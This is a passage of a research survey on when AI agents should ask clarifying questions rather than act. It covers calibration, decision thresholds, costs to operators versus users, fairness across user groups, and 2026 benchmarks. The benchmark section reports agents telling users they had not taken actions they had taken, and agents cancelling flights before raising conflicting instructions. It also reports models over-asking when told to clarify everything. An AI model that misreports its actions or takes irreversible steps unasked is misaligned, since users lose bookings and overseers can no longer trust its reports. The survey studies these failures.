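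Calibration can change again once an agent starts using tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's stated confidence with and without tools, on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% for a version trained to search the web. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% for a version trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code gives clear feedback on errors, while search returns noisy material that can make a wrong answer look supported. The test did not include misread requests, but an agent that searches for the wrong meaning of "flash" will find plenty of pages about it, so its confidence could well rise too.

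Ma and colleagues list calibrated confidence among the conditions for a router to safely assign work based on agents' descriptions of themselves.

### What the user means and how to do it

An agent can be very confident that it knows how to cancel a meeting without knowing which meeting the user has in mind. It can also know which meeting the user means but be unable to find the right button. If it reports a single confidence score for both understanding the request and carrying it out, a low score could be a reason either to ask the user or to try another method. A high score may mean only that the agent can easily carry out an arbitrary interpretation.

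*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) changes the prompt so that the agent reports how incomplete the request is separately from how confident it is that its chosen action will help complete the task. The agent rates incompleteness before each step. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

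Statisticians usually distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that is irreducible, but this distinction doesn't settle whether an agent should ask the user for clarification. As Matsnev explains, the same doubt about a request can count as irreducible if the agent has to decide now and as reducible if it can ask the user.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks. Half the requests in each test lacked a detail, such as a product's color or the object to be moved. The comparison agents could also ask for clarification, but they reported only one confidence. Averaging the results for the five models gives the following shares of correct decisions about whether to ask:

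| Tasks | One confidence | Separate rating for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 32% | 49% |
| Household | 58% | 68% |

The separate rating helped on both tests, but on the shopping tasks it only brought the agents up to chance, which is 50%. GPT-5.1 asked about just 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Matsnev made the requests incomplete by deleting words, and real users may leave out details in ways that are easier or harder to detect.

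Separating the ratings did not make confidence in the actions reliable either. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every test with every prompt, with calibration errors between 24 and 66 points. Matsnev suggests that an agent asked to rate an action it has just chosen tends to justify the choice. The extra instructions may also distract the agent from the task. Average success across the tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the separate ratings, which could be due to chance. But GPT-5.1's success on a test using copies of real websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

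### When one group's confidence is wrong

Calibration can look perfect overall and still be poor for some users. Take 1,000 requests to which a classifier gives a confidence of exactly 0.90:

| | Requests | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 92% | −2 points |
| Group B | 100 | 72 | 72% | +18 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

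The overall calibration error is zero because group A's slight underconfidence cancels group B's large overconfidence. An operator with a threshold of 0.85 would act on all 1,000 requests without asking. It would misread 8% of group A's requests and 28% of group B's, and the overall figures would not show the difference.

Temperature scaling can't correct this gap between groups if the operator fits one temperature to everyone, because confidence already matches accuracy overall. A conformal guarantee can hide the same gap, since sets that contain the right intent 92% of the time for group A and 72% for group B can still meet a 90% target overall. Some versions of conformal prediction set a target for each group, but they need labelled requests from every group and a way to tell which group a new request belongs to.

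A model's confidence can be much less reliable in some languages than in others. In Grimbly's study, seven open models answered the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. For token probabilities, it averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Confidence that the models stated in words was less well calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, but not in English.

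Part of the gap may arise because the questions were harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to make accuracy equal across languages, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still answered the African-language versions less accurately, so neither comparison settles the cause. Exam questions also differ from requests to an assistant, but Grimbly cites separate research in which English requests passed a single threshold more often than requests in other languages.

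Correcting the confidence scores for each language lowered the calibration error but did not let the models answer more questions safely. To make errors no more often than it did in English, a model would have to decline all but 7.6% of the African-language questions. The correction changed the scores but not their order, so the model still couldn't use them to pick out its right answers.

Group B would face the same problem. If the operator corrected the group's confidence from 0.90 to 0.72, all 100 requests would fall below the threshold of 0.85. The system would then ask 100 questions to prevent 28 errors, and 72 people whose requests it had classified correctly would have to answer one. Group A would still get its requests carried out immediately. Correcting the confidence would prevent many wrong actions for group B, but only a classifier that was more accurate for the group could also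 avoid the extra questions.

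## When asking is worth more than guessing

Even with well-calibrated confidence, whether a system should act on its guess also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea of a classifier that can decline to guess to Chow's "reject option" of 1970. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives an early account of how an assistant should choose between acting and asking.

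### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz worked on LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz first considers only acting and not acting. The user either has the goal or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes, and each has a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are:

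eu(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

eu(not act) = p × u(not act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(not act, no goal)

Here, p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence in the message. The system should act if the first value is higher. The threshold for acting is the single probability at which the two values are equal.

Asking the user a question is a third option, and its expected utility is calculated in the same way. Asking is usually worse than immediately doing what the user wanted, but better than doing something they didn't want. The utilities below are invented to illustrate this.

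| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If LookOut can't ask, it should act whenever p is above 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when p is below 31%, ask when p is between 31% and 80%, and act when p is above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more harmful when the user is concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before opening one. On a large screen, the window covers less of the user's work. If that raised the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.3, the upper threshold in the example would fall from 80% to 67%. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold still implies a view about harms and benefits.

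*Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to conversation. Its prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled front-desk requests at Microsoft, such as calling a shuttle. It compared the trouble of asking a question now with the trouble of going back over the conversation later. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) suggests that people make the same comparison when they talk to each other.

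The wording of a clarifying question affects how people receive it. In the 1999 study, 104 people imagined a receptionist who hadn't understood them. They preferred being asked "can you repeat that?" to being told that the receptionist needed more information.

### A rule for when to ask

Once a user has made a request, doing nothing is seldom a sensible option, so the choice is between acting and asking. Let p be the probability that the system's guess is right, c the cost of a question, and L the loss from a wrong action, including the work of undoing it. Suppose that a question always settles the matter. Acting then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while asking costs c whether or not the guess was right. The system should act only if (1 − p) × L is less than c, which means:

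p > 1 − c/L

This is a special case of Horvitz's upper threshold, in which a correct action takes none of the user's time and a question always takes the same amount. If undoing an error takes the user 60 seconds and answering a question takes 10, the threshold is 1 − 10/60, or about 0.83. At a confidence of 0.90, acting takes an average of 6 seconds of the user's time, so asking would waste time. At 0.75, the average is 15 seconds, so the system should ask.

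Only the ratio of c to L matters, so using a single threshold for every intent means treating all errors as equally serious relative to a question. If the scores from Amazon's Lex were true probabilities, its default threshold of 0.4 would suit errors about 1.7 times as serious as asking a question. That threshold might be reasonable for playing a song, but it would be too low for moving money.

The right threshold can vary widely even within one conversation. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) analyzed a Swedish spoken system that guided 16 people through a virtual city. He measured costs in syllables spoken by the user and the system, because the total best predicted user satisfaction. The ranges in the table follow from his cost formulas.

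| What the system thinks it heard | Cost of wrongly accepting it | Confidence at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 syllables | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 syllables | 0.11 to 0.76 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 syllables | Never |

The system should discard its guess below each range and carry on with it above. A misheard destination can send the user all the way to the wrong place, so the system should nearly always check the destination. A mistake about a building's height rules out few possible locations, so asking about it isn't worthwhile. Skantze had not yet tested a system that used these thresholds, and using them would change the costs.

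Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that developers have to tune fixed thresholds by hand for each task. Their alternative is to estimate how much each possible question q would improve the result:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected utility of the best action given the system's current beliefs b. Each y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and b_y is what the system would believe after hearing it. The system asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds its cost. A question that removes all uncertainty is worth (1 − p) × L, which gives the simple rule again.

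The longer formula also rules out questions whose answers wouldn't change what the system does. Suppose a user types "cancel Thursday" and has a meeting this Thursday but nothing next Thursday. Asking which Thursday they mean would reduce uncertainty, but the system would cancel the same meeting either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* makes this criticism of methods that ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

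### The operator's costs and the user's

The operator sets the threshold but bears only part of the loss from a mistake, because many users fix mistakes without telling anyone. Suppose an error still takes 60 seconds of the user's time, but the operator counts only 20 of them, through complaints and lost customers. A question interrupts every user who gets one, so suppose the operator counts all 10 seconds of it. The operator's threshold is then 1 − 10/20, or 0.50.

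| Confidence | Average cost of acting, for the user | Average cost of acting, for the operator | Cost of asking | Better for the user | Better for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds | Ask | Ask |
| 0.70 | 18 seconds | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | Ask | Act |
| 0.90 | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | Act | Act |

When the probability of guessing correctly is between 0.50 and 0.83, the operator guesses but the user would rather be asked. Better calibration won't help, because the operator and user can agree that a guess has a 70% chance of being right and still disagree about whether to ask.

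The operator and the user want different thresholds because the operator bears a larger share of the burden of questions than of the harm from errors. If it counted a third of each, its threshold would be the same as the user's. The operator's threshold can also be higher than the user's. If a company had to refund wrong purchases, and each refund was as bad for it as 200 seconds of delay, it would set a threshold of 0.95 and ask some questions that users would rather skip.

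Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, show how an operator's own costs enter such a calculation. They studied VoiceDialer, Microsoft's automated directory line, which had to decide when to transfer a caller to a receptionist. In about 60,000 logged calls, the system connected 45% of callers by itself, 25% asked for a receptionist, and 13% hung up. To minimize the caller's total time, their first policy transferred a caller as soon as the expected time left with the automated system exceeded the wait for a receptionist.

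They then outlined, but did not test, a fuller calculation from the organization's point of view. It adds the cost of the software, the receptionists' work and the loss when a caller hangs up. It also includes callers' waiting and frustration, but someone has to assign these a dollar value. If the organization sets that value too low, the policy that minimizes its costs can keep callers in a system they would prefer to leave.

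The same conflict affects the choice between AI models. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyzes a game in which a provider chooses how to route requests between a standard model and a reasoning model, and users decide whether to keep trying or give up. Users pay a flat subscription, so each attempt costs them only time. Suppose both models are worth waiting for:

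| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 25% | 90% |
| User's wait per attempt | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| User's average wait per completed task | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Provider's average cost per completed task | 4 cents | 5.6 cents |

The provider does better with the standard model and users do better with the reasoning model, a conflict that Mahmood finds can become extreme when users are unlikely to cancel. If an abandoned task costs the provider less than a completed one (here, less than 4 cents), the provider can save money by slowing both models until users give up. This is a mathematical result, not evidence that any provider does it. It also assumes users know how the provider routes their requests, which they usually don't.

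### Corrections and irreversible actions

Sometimes acting gives the system the same information as asking. If an assistant plays the wrong song, the user can name the right one, and little is lost. REVOIR, the method proposed in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore compares asking a question with acting and perhaps receiving a correction. It can ask fewer questions when mistakes are easy to correct, but a correction comes too late if the action can't be undone.

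Corrections also depend on the user noticing the mistake. Skantze's system could repeat a word back and move on instead of asking for confirmation, for example by saying "Ok, a red building" before its next question. When the word was wrong, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. Skantze suggests that many users didn't recognize what the repetition was for, partly because the system's intonation did little to make it clear.

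An estimate of L should therefore include mistakes that users don't notice at first. Suppose a user loses 60 seconds to a mistake they notice immediately and 600 to one they discover later. If users notice 90% of mistakes immediately, the average loss is 114 seconds and the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91. If they notice only half immediately, the threshold rises to 0.97.

For irreversible actions, the confidence threshold for acting without asking can be too high to use. Suppose an agent might permanently delete a file that would take two hours to recreate. If asking takes 10 seconds, the threshold is 1 − 10/7,200, or 0.9986. To be 95% sure that the error rate at this level of confidence is low enough, an operator would need about 2,100 labelled requests with no mistakes. Most operators won't have that evidence for each kind of action, so always asking is probably the better policy.

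The operator can also make the action easier to undo. If the agent moves the file to a trash folder, where the user can restore it in a minute, the threshold returns to 0.83. Horvitz similarly recommends doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. If it's unclear which meeting the user wants to cancel, an agent could draft the cancellation message without sending it.

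In a long task, a wrong assumption takes more work to correct the more the agent builds on it, which is a reason to ask early. But at the start, the agent may not know which details will matter. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats deciding when to ask as another value-of-information problem and cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people complete a task. LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer messages, because users spent more time reading them before they were ready to schedule anything.

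### Questions that fail

The simple rule assumes that every question settles the matter. In Skantze's data, when the system asked about something it had heard correctly, users failed to confirm it 33% of the time. Let s be the probability that a question works, and suppose that the system otherwise acts on its original guess. Asking then costs c + (1 − s) × (1 − p) × L, so the system should act without asking if:

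p > 1 − c/(s × L)

If a question takes 10 seconds and an error wastes 60, asking saves time on average when the system's confidence in its guess is below 0.83. If only two in three questions work, that threshold falls to 0.75. A system that asks bad questions should therefore guess more often, although its users would gain more if the operator improved the questions.

The system can ask again, but users lose patience. In the Bayesian Receptionist, the penalty for asking a question rose quickly with the number of questions about the same request. If the penalty doubled each time, from 10 seconds to 20 and then 40, the threshold for acting without another question would fall from 0.83 to 0.67 and then 0.33. Acting on a guess that is probably wrong serves users poorly, so the system needs an option besides asking and guessing.

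In a demonstration from *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, a user kept rejecting guesses made by Presenter, Paek and Horvitz's slide-show assistant. After the third turn, troubleshooting became a better choice than asking for another confirmation. If troubleshooting failed too, Presenter could only apologize and end the conversation, whereas a company's telephone line can transfer the caller to a person.

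### One threshold for two groups

In the previous section's example, a classifier gave requests from groups A and B the same confidence, 0.90, but was right for 92% of group A's requests and 72% of group B's. If an error takes 60 seconds of a user's time, guessing loses an average of 4.8 seconds per request for group A and 16.8 for group B. A question that takes 10 seconds and prevents the error would therefore save time on average only for group B.

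| | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% × 60 = 4.8 seconds | 10 seconds | Act |
| Group B | 28% × 60 = 16.8 seconds | 10 seconds | Ask |

The stated confidence of 0.90 is above the users' threshold of 0.83, so the system acts on every request. Each request from group B takes an average of 6.8 seconds longer than it would if the system asked. The operator could set a higher threshold for group B or correct the confidence scores to 0.72 for group B and 0.92 for the other group. With corrected scores, a single threshold of 0.83 leads to the better choice for both groups. Separate thresholds for the uncorrected scores would have the same effect, so they also hold both groups to the same standard of actual risk.

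Correcting the scores won't be enough to make the system ask Group B questions if the operator uses its own threshold of 0.50. The system's corrected confidence for Group B is 0.72, which is still above that threshold, and acting without asking loses the operator only 5.6 seconds on average. The system will ask Group B questions only if the operator corrects the scores and also counts more of users' losses from errors.

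For group B, asking a 10-second question is also better than guessing only if the answer settles what the user meant at least 60% of the time. If it does so half the time, group B loses an average of 18.4 seconds with asking, compared with 16.8 with guessing. This is a risk for voice assistants, because a system that mishears someone's request may well mishear the answer too. Buttons on a screen would avoid that problem for people who can use them.

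### More questions for the people it misreads

As noted in the previous section, one objection to asking group B more often is that most of the people who get a question don't need it. Asking more often still saves the group 680 seconds per 100 requests, because each prevented error saves 50 seconds and each needless question takes only 10. Even with that saving, the group loses an average of 10 seconds per request, more than twice group A's 4.8.

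Research on classifiers that abstain when unsure raises a similar concern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy, because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, a classifier that uses a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work showing that abstaining can harm some groups even when it raises overall accuracy.

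A clarifying question should do less harm than abstaining, because a user who answers it can still get what they asked for. These studies also describe groups whose requests get low confidence, while confidence was too high for group B. The same people could get needless questions about some requests and wrong actions on others.

Another objection is that separate thresholds may require the system to guess which group a user belongs to. Suppose 900 requests come from group A and 100 from group B, and the system infers the group from the user's voice. It correctly identifies 80 of group B's requests but also assigns 90 of group A's, or 10%, to group B. More than half of the people it asks are therefore from group A. Group B saves 544 seconds and group A loses 468, so almost all the benefit disappears. If the system misidentified 12% of group A's requests, the policy would waste more time than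 it saved. Many people would also object to an assistant that tries to infer their race, nationality or disability from how they speak.

A system could instead rely on each user's own history. If someone often corrects it, the system can lower its confidence for that person without assigning them to a group. But new users have no history, and people who don't notice mistakes don't correct them.

Users could also set the threshold themselves, as they could in LookOut. Someone who chooses "always ask before cancelling anything" doesn't have to reveal who they are, and the system no longer relies on the operator's estimate of how much a mistake would harm them. This helps only people who find the setting and change it, so the operator still chooses, through the default, how often the system asks everyone else.

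## How systems ask, and what asking gains

Clarifying questions vary much more in quality than the rule for when to ask allows for, since it mostly treats each one as taking a fixed time and settling what the user meant. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) shows how much a good question can help a search engine, using Qulac, a collection it introduced of more than 10,000 questions and answers about search topics with several meanings or aspects. According to *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022), paid workers wrote questions that a search engine might ask, and workers then answered each one as if they were interested in a particular aspect of the topic. When the best question for each search was chosen with hindsight, the share of searches whose first result was relevant rose by more than 150%.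 A 150% rise would take a share of 20%, for example, to 50%.

A working search engine has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question at all, and to choose one before knowing which will help. *ConvAI3* (2020) presented ClariQ, an extension of Qulac that adds topics needing no clarification. Language models can now easily write a fluent question about almost any request, but they often don't ask one.

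### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that recognize ambiguity also ask about it. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", for example, depends on the country. Ten models received each question twice, once with a prompt telling them to answer it and once with a prompt asking whether it was ambiguous. A separate model then checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

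Most models correctly labelled around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When the prompt told them to answer, they nearly always did. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them ask clarifying questions even less often. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they couldn't show what the user meant. A page with the American start date answers the MasterChef question only if the user meant the American series. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. An AI search system may therefore be least likely to ask for clarification just after it has retrieved a relevant page.

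The study probably overstates the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it, because a model had to depart from its instructions to ask a question. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may reflect a general tendency to say "ambiguous". All ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

More recent agents ask more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 21% to 25% of tasks, depending on the type of task. That rate doesn't show whether it asked in the right cases. Measuring that requires a test where asking is sometimes a mistake.

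### Acting and holding back

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair gives the agent everything it needs, and the other is the same task with one change, such as a missing detail, that makes it wrong to act. To pass the pair, the agent has to carry out the first task and either ask or refuse in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

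None of the 17 models passed more than 60% of the pairs. On average, they passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should hold back. Two of the eight kinds of change concern what the user wants. The table shows the share of pairs that each of four models passed.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
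| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |

Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, no model scored higher than GLM-5's 53.3% on ambiguous actions. Ambiguous actions may be harder than missing details because they can leave every slot filled, so the agent has no empty slot to detect.

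An agent should be more careful when a mistake would do more harm, but the models showed no sign of this. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that could involve changing data and 61.8% of the information-only tasks. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which time a question was too late to save the original seat.

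More capable models were not always better at judging when to hold back. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. Developers have since released stronger models, but this pattern suggests that they have to train models specifically to judge when to hold back.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

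The value-of-information formula averages over every answer a user might give, which is impractical when both the request and the answer can be any text. Two methods from 2026 avoid that calculation by measuring, during training, how much each question helped after a simulated user answered it. The model learns to ask the kinds of questions that helped.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call their method CIGAsk. It works as follows:

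1. The model makes five attempts at the same request. In each attempt, it can ask up to three questions before it answers.
2. GPT-4o plays the user and replies to each question. It has access to what the user really meant.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed.
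4. The training program calculates a reward for each attempt and adjusts the model towards the choices that earned more.

The third step gives the information gain, where y is the correct answer:

IG = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

For an attempt with one question, the total reward is:

R = F + 0.3 × IG + B

F measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer. B is a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.

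One test request, about a table that covered both 2018 and 2019, was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" A model guided only by a prompt asked for "more context". The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

A hypothetical example shows how the reward separates these two questions. Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct answer a 40% probability without any reply. If the reply "2019" raises this to 80%, the information gain is log 2, or 0.69, which adds 0.21 to the reward. If the reply to the vague question raises it only to 42%, the gain is 0.05, which adds about 0.015.

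Information gain can't teach a model to start asking, because a model that never asks never receives it. The bonus B fills this gap:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

These values imply a threshold. Let a be the probability that a request is ambiguous. Asking then earns an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a), and not asking earns −0.3a. The first is larger when:

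a > 1/3

Counting only the bonus, the model therefore does best by asking about any request with more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. If developers also gave +0.3 for not asking about a clear request, the threshold would rise to one half.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial reports. The F1 score in the table measures how well its answers matched the correct ones.

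| Version | F1 | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model ask or answer | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

When it was only prompted, the model asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones. The bonus mainly taught it when to ask. Information gain made the questions more useful, raising F1 from 0.700 to 0.768 on the requests where the model asked something. These scores come from one training run per version.

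CIGAsk still asks many needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At that rate, out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so 61% of its questions would go to people whose requests were already clear. Li and colleagues also warn that the model learns what is ambiguous from annotators' judgments, so it may work better for some people than for others, depending on how they phrase things.

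Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. They add a separate small model to an agent that serves simulated airline and retail customers. After the agent uses a tool, the small model examines the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

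G is a description of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the reply. Dividing by L puts long and short descriptions on the same scale. Asking no question scores zero, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict scores below zero, so this method needs no separate penalty for needless questions.

If the simulated customer revealed its whole goal in response to any question, the small model could get a high reward by asking vague ones. Deng and colleagues therefore had the customer reveal details only when a question was specific and relevant.

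Across five agents, the average completion rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and almost no increase in total steps. With an untrained model more than four times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the completion rate fell slightly to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from airline requests, but the test had only 50 of these, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Misunderstanding the customer explained only some of the failures. One of the weaker agents completed 15.4% of tasks with a vague request, 17.8% with the trained model's help, and 18.0% when it received the full goal at the start, so most of its failures had other causes. In another test, allowing more questions raised the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing still more either didn't help or lowered it. Deng and colleagues think the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

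The two methods differ in which model judges the questions. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, and its average reward rose steadily. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy. When they used the model being trained instead, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, which they attribute to the standard for a good question shifting as the model learns. The two groups tested different tasks, so a frozen judge may matter more for some tasks than for others.

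### When a model tries to clarify everything

An operator that rents a commercial model usually can't train it this way, but it can give the model instructions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of instructions for GPT-5.4. Each request came with a hidden list of preferences that determined what it meant. A simulated user revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or gave an answer that conflicted with it. Conversations could last up to ten turns.

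The table shows results for AmbigQA. The middle four columns are averages per conversation. Irrelevant questions count for less at the start, when the model has little information about what the user wants. A clean conversation has no incorrect assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
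|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Clarify every ambiguity | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| DisPO | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

When the model was instructed to clarify everything and assume nothing, it made about two thirds fewer incorrect assumptions, but conversations more than doubled in length. The model asked again about points the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had interpreted correctly. Sometimes it split an answer into finer and finer distinctions. If the user explained which sense of "why" they meant, for example, the model might then ask about variations of that sense.

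Dutta and colleagues describe accuracy as largely stable and don't explain the drop. Chance probably doesn't account for all of the 3.7 points, because accuracy typically varied by less than one point when they repeated their tests of DisPO. Longer conversations may be part of the cause. The same instructions lowered accuracy on database queries from 66.2% to 61.7%, and those conversations also became much longer. On requests for charts, conversations grew by only half a turn and accuracy rose slightly. Long conversations may distract the model, or some may reach the ten-turn limit before it gives a correct answer.

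The comparison also favors guessing because the simulated user corrects any wrong assumption it finds in an answer. Real users often let mistakes pass, as Skantze found with a spoken guide, so many of a guessing model's wrong answers could go uncorrected.

The third row, DisPO, is the researchers' own method, a fixed set of instructions they developed with an automated coding assistant that looked for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. The instructions tell the model to ask only about real ambiguities, to put all its questions in one message, and to treat each answer as final. They also tell it to follow ordinary conventions without asking, but not to assume that the best-known meaning is the right one.

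DisPO produced the highest share of clean conversations on all three collections of requests tested. On AmbigQA, it added 0.20 turns and removed 0.13 incorrect assumptions per conversation, or about 1.5 extra turns for each assumption avoided, compared with about 4.3 for clarifying everything. But DisPO removed only 16% of the incorrect assumptions. It is the better choice when the user can fix a wrong answer with one more message, but clarifying everything could still be worthwhile when a wrong assumption might send money to the wrong account. Every request in these tests was ambiguous, and DisPO was told this in its instructions, so the tests didn't measure how often it would ask about clear requests.

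A question also helps only if the model can use the answer. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open models planning puzzles in which a user had stated only some of their goals. None of the models asked anything until the researchers told them to. On puzzles about stacking blocks, Gemma 4 listed exactly the right goals 13% of the time without asking and 42% of the time after asking. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5 did worse after asking, dropping from 52% to 37%. After asking, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The model that played the user also gave some false answers, which may have contributed.

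Requiring current agents to ask more questions may help little. *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every task. Its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on one set of information tasks and fell from 0.58 to 0.47 on a set of 36 tasks that required action. Both changes could have been due to chance, but the agent needed eight or nine more steps per task. Perhaps it was already asking in most of the cases where a question would help.

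### Alternatives to a question

An agent that lacks a detail can look for it before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person with two coding agents. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If both agents ask, both questions need the same person's attention. Each agent could instead search existing records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Searching takes time and may find nothing, whereas asking early lets the person reply while the agent works on something else. The agent could also withdraw its question if it no longer needs the answer.

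If the agent can't find the detail, it can guess and let the user check the guess. It can act and state its assumption, or preview its plan and wait for approval. To compare the options using invented figures, suppose the agent guesses right 75% of the time. Users take 2 seconds to read a stated assumption, 5 to approve a preview and 10 to answer a question, and their answer always supplies the missing detail. They notice 80% of the wrong guesses that the agent discloses, but none that it makes silently. Correcting a preview takes 10 seconds.

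If the action is easy to undo, a mistake takes 10 seconds to fix when the user notices it immediately and 60 seconds otherwise. If the action is irreversible, every mistake takes 600 seconds to make up for.

| What the agent does | Average time lost if undo is easy | Average time lost if the action is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Acts silently | 15 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Acts and states its assumption | 7 seconds | 152 seconds |
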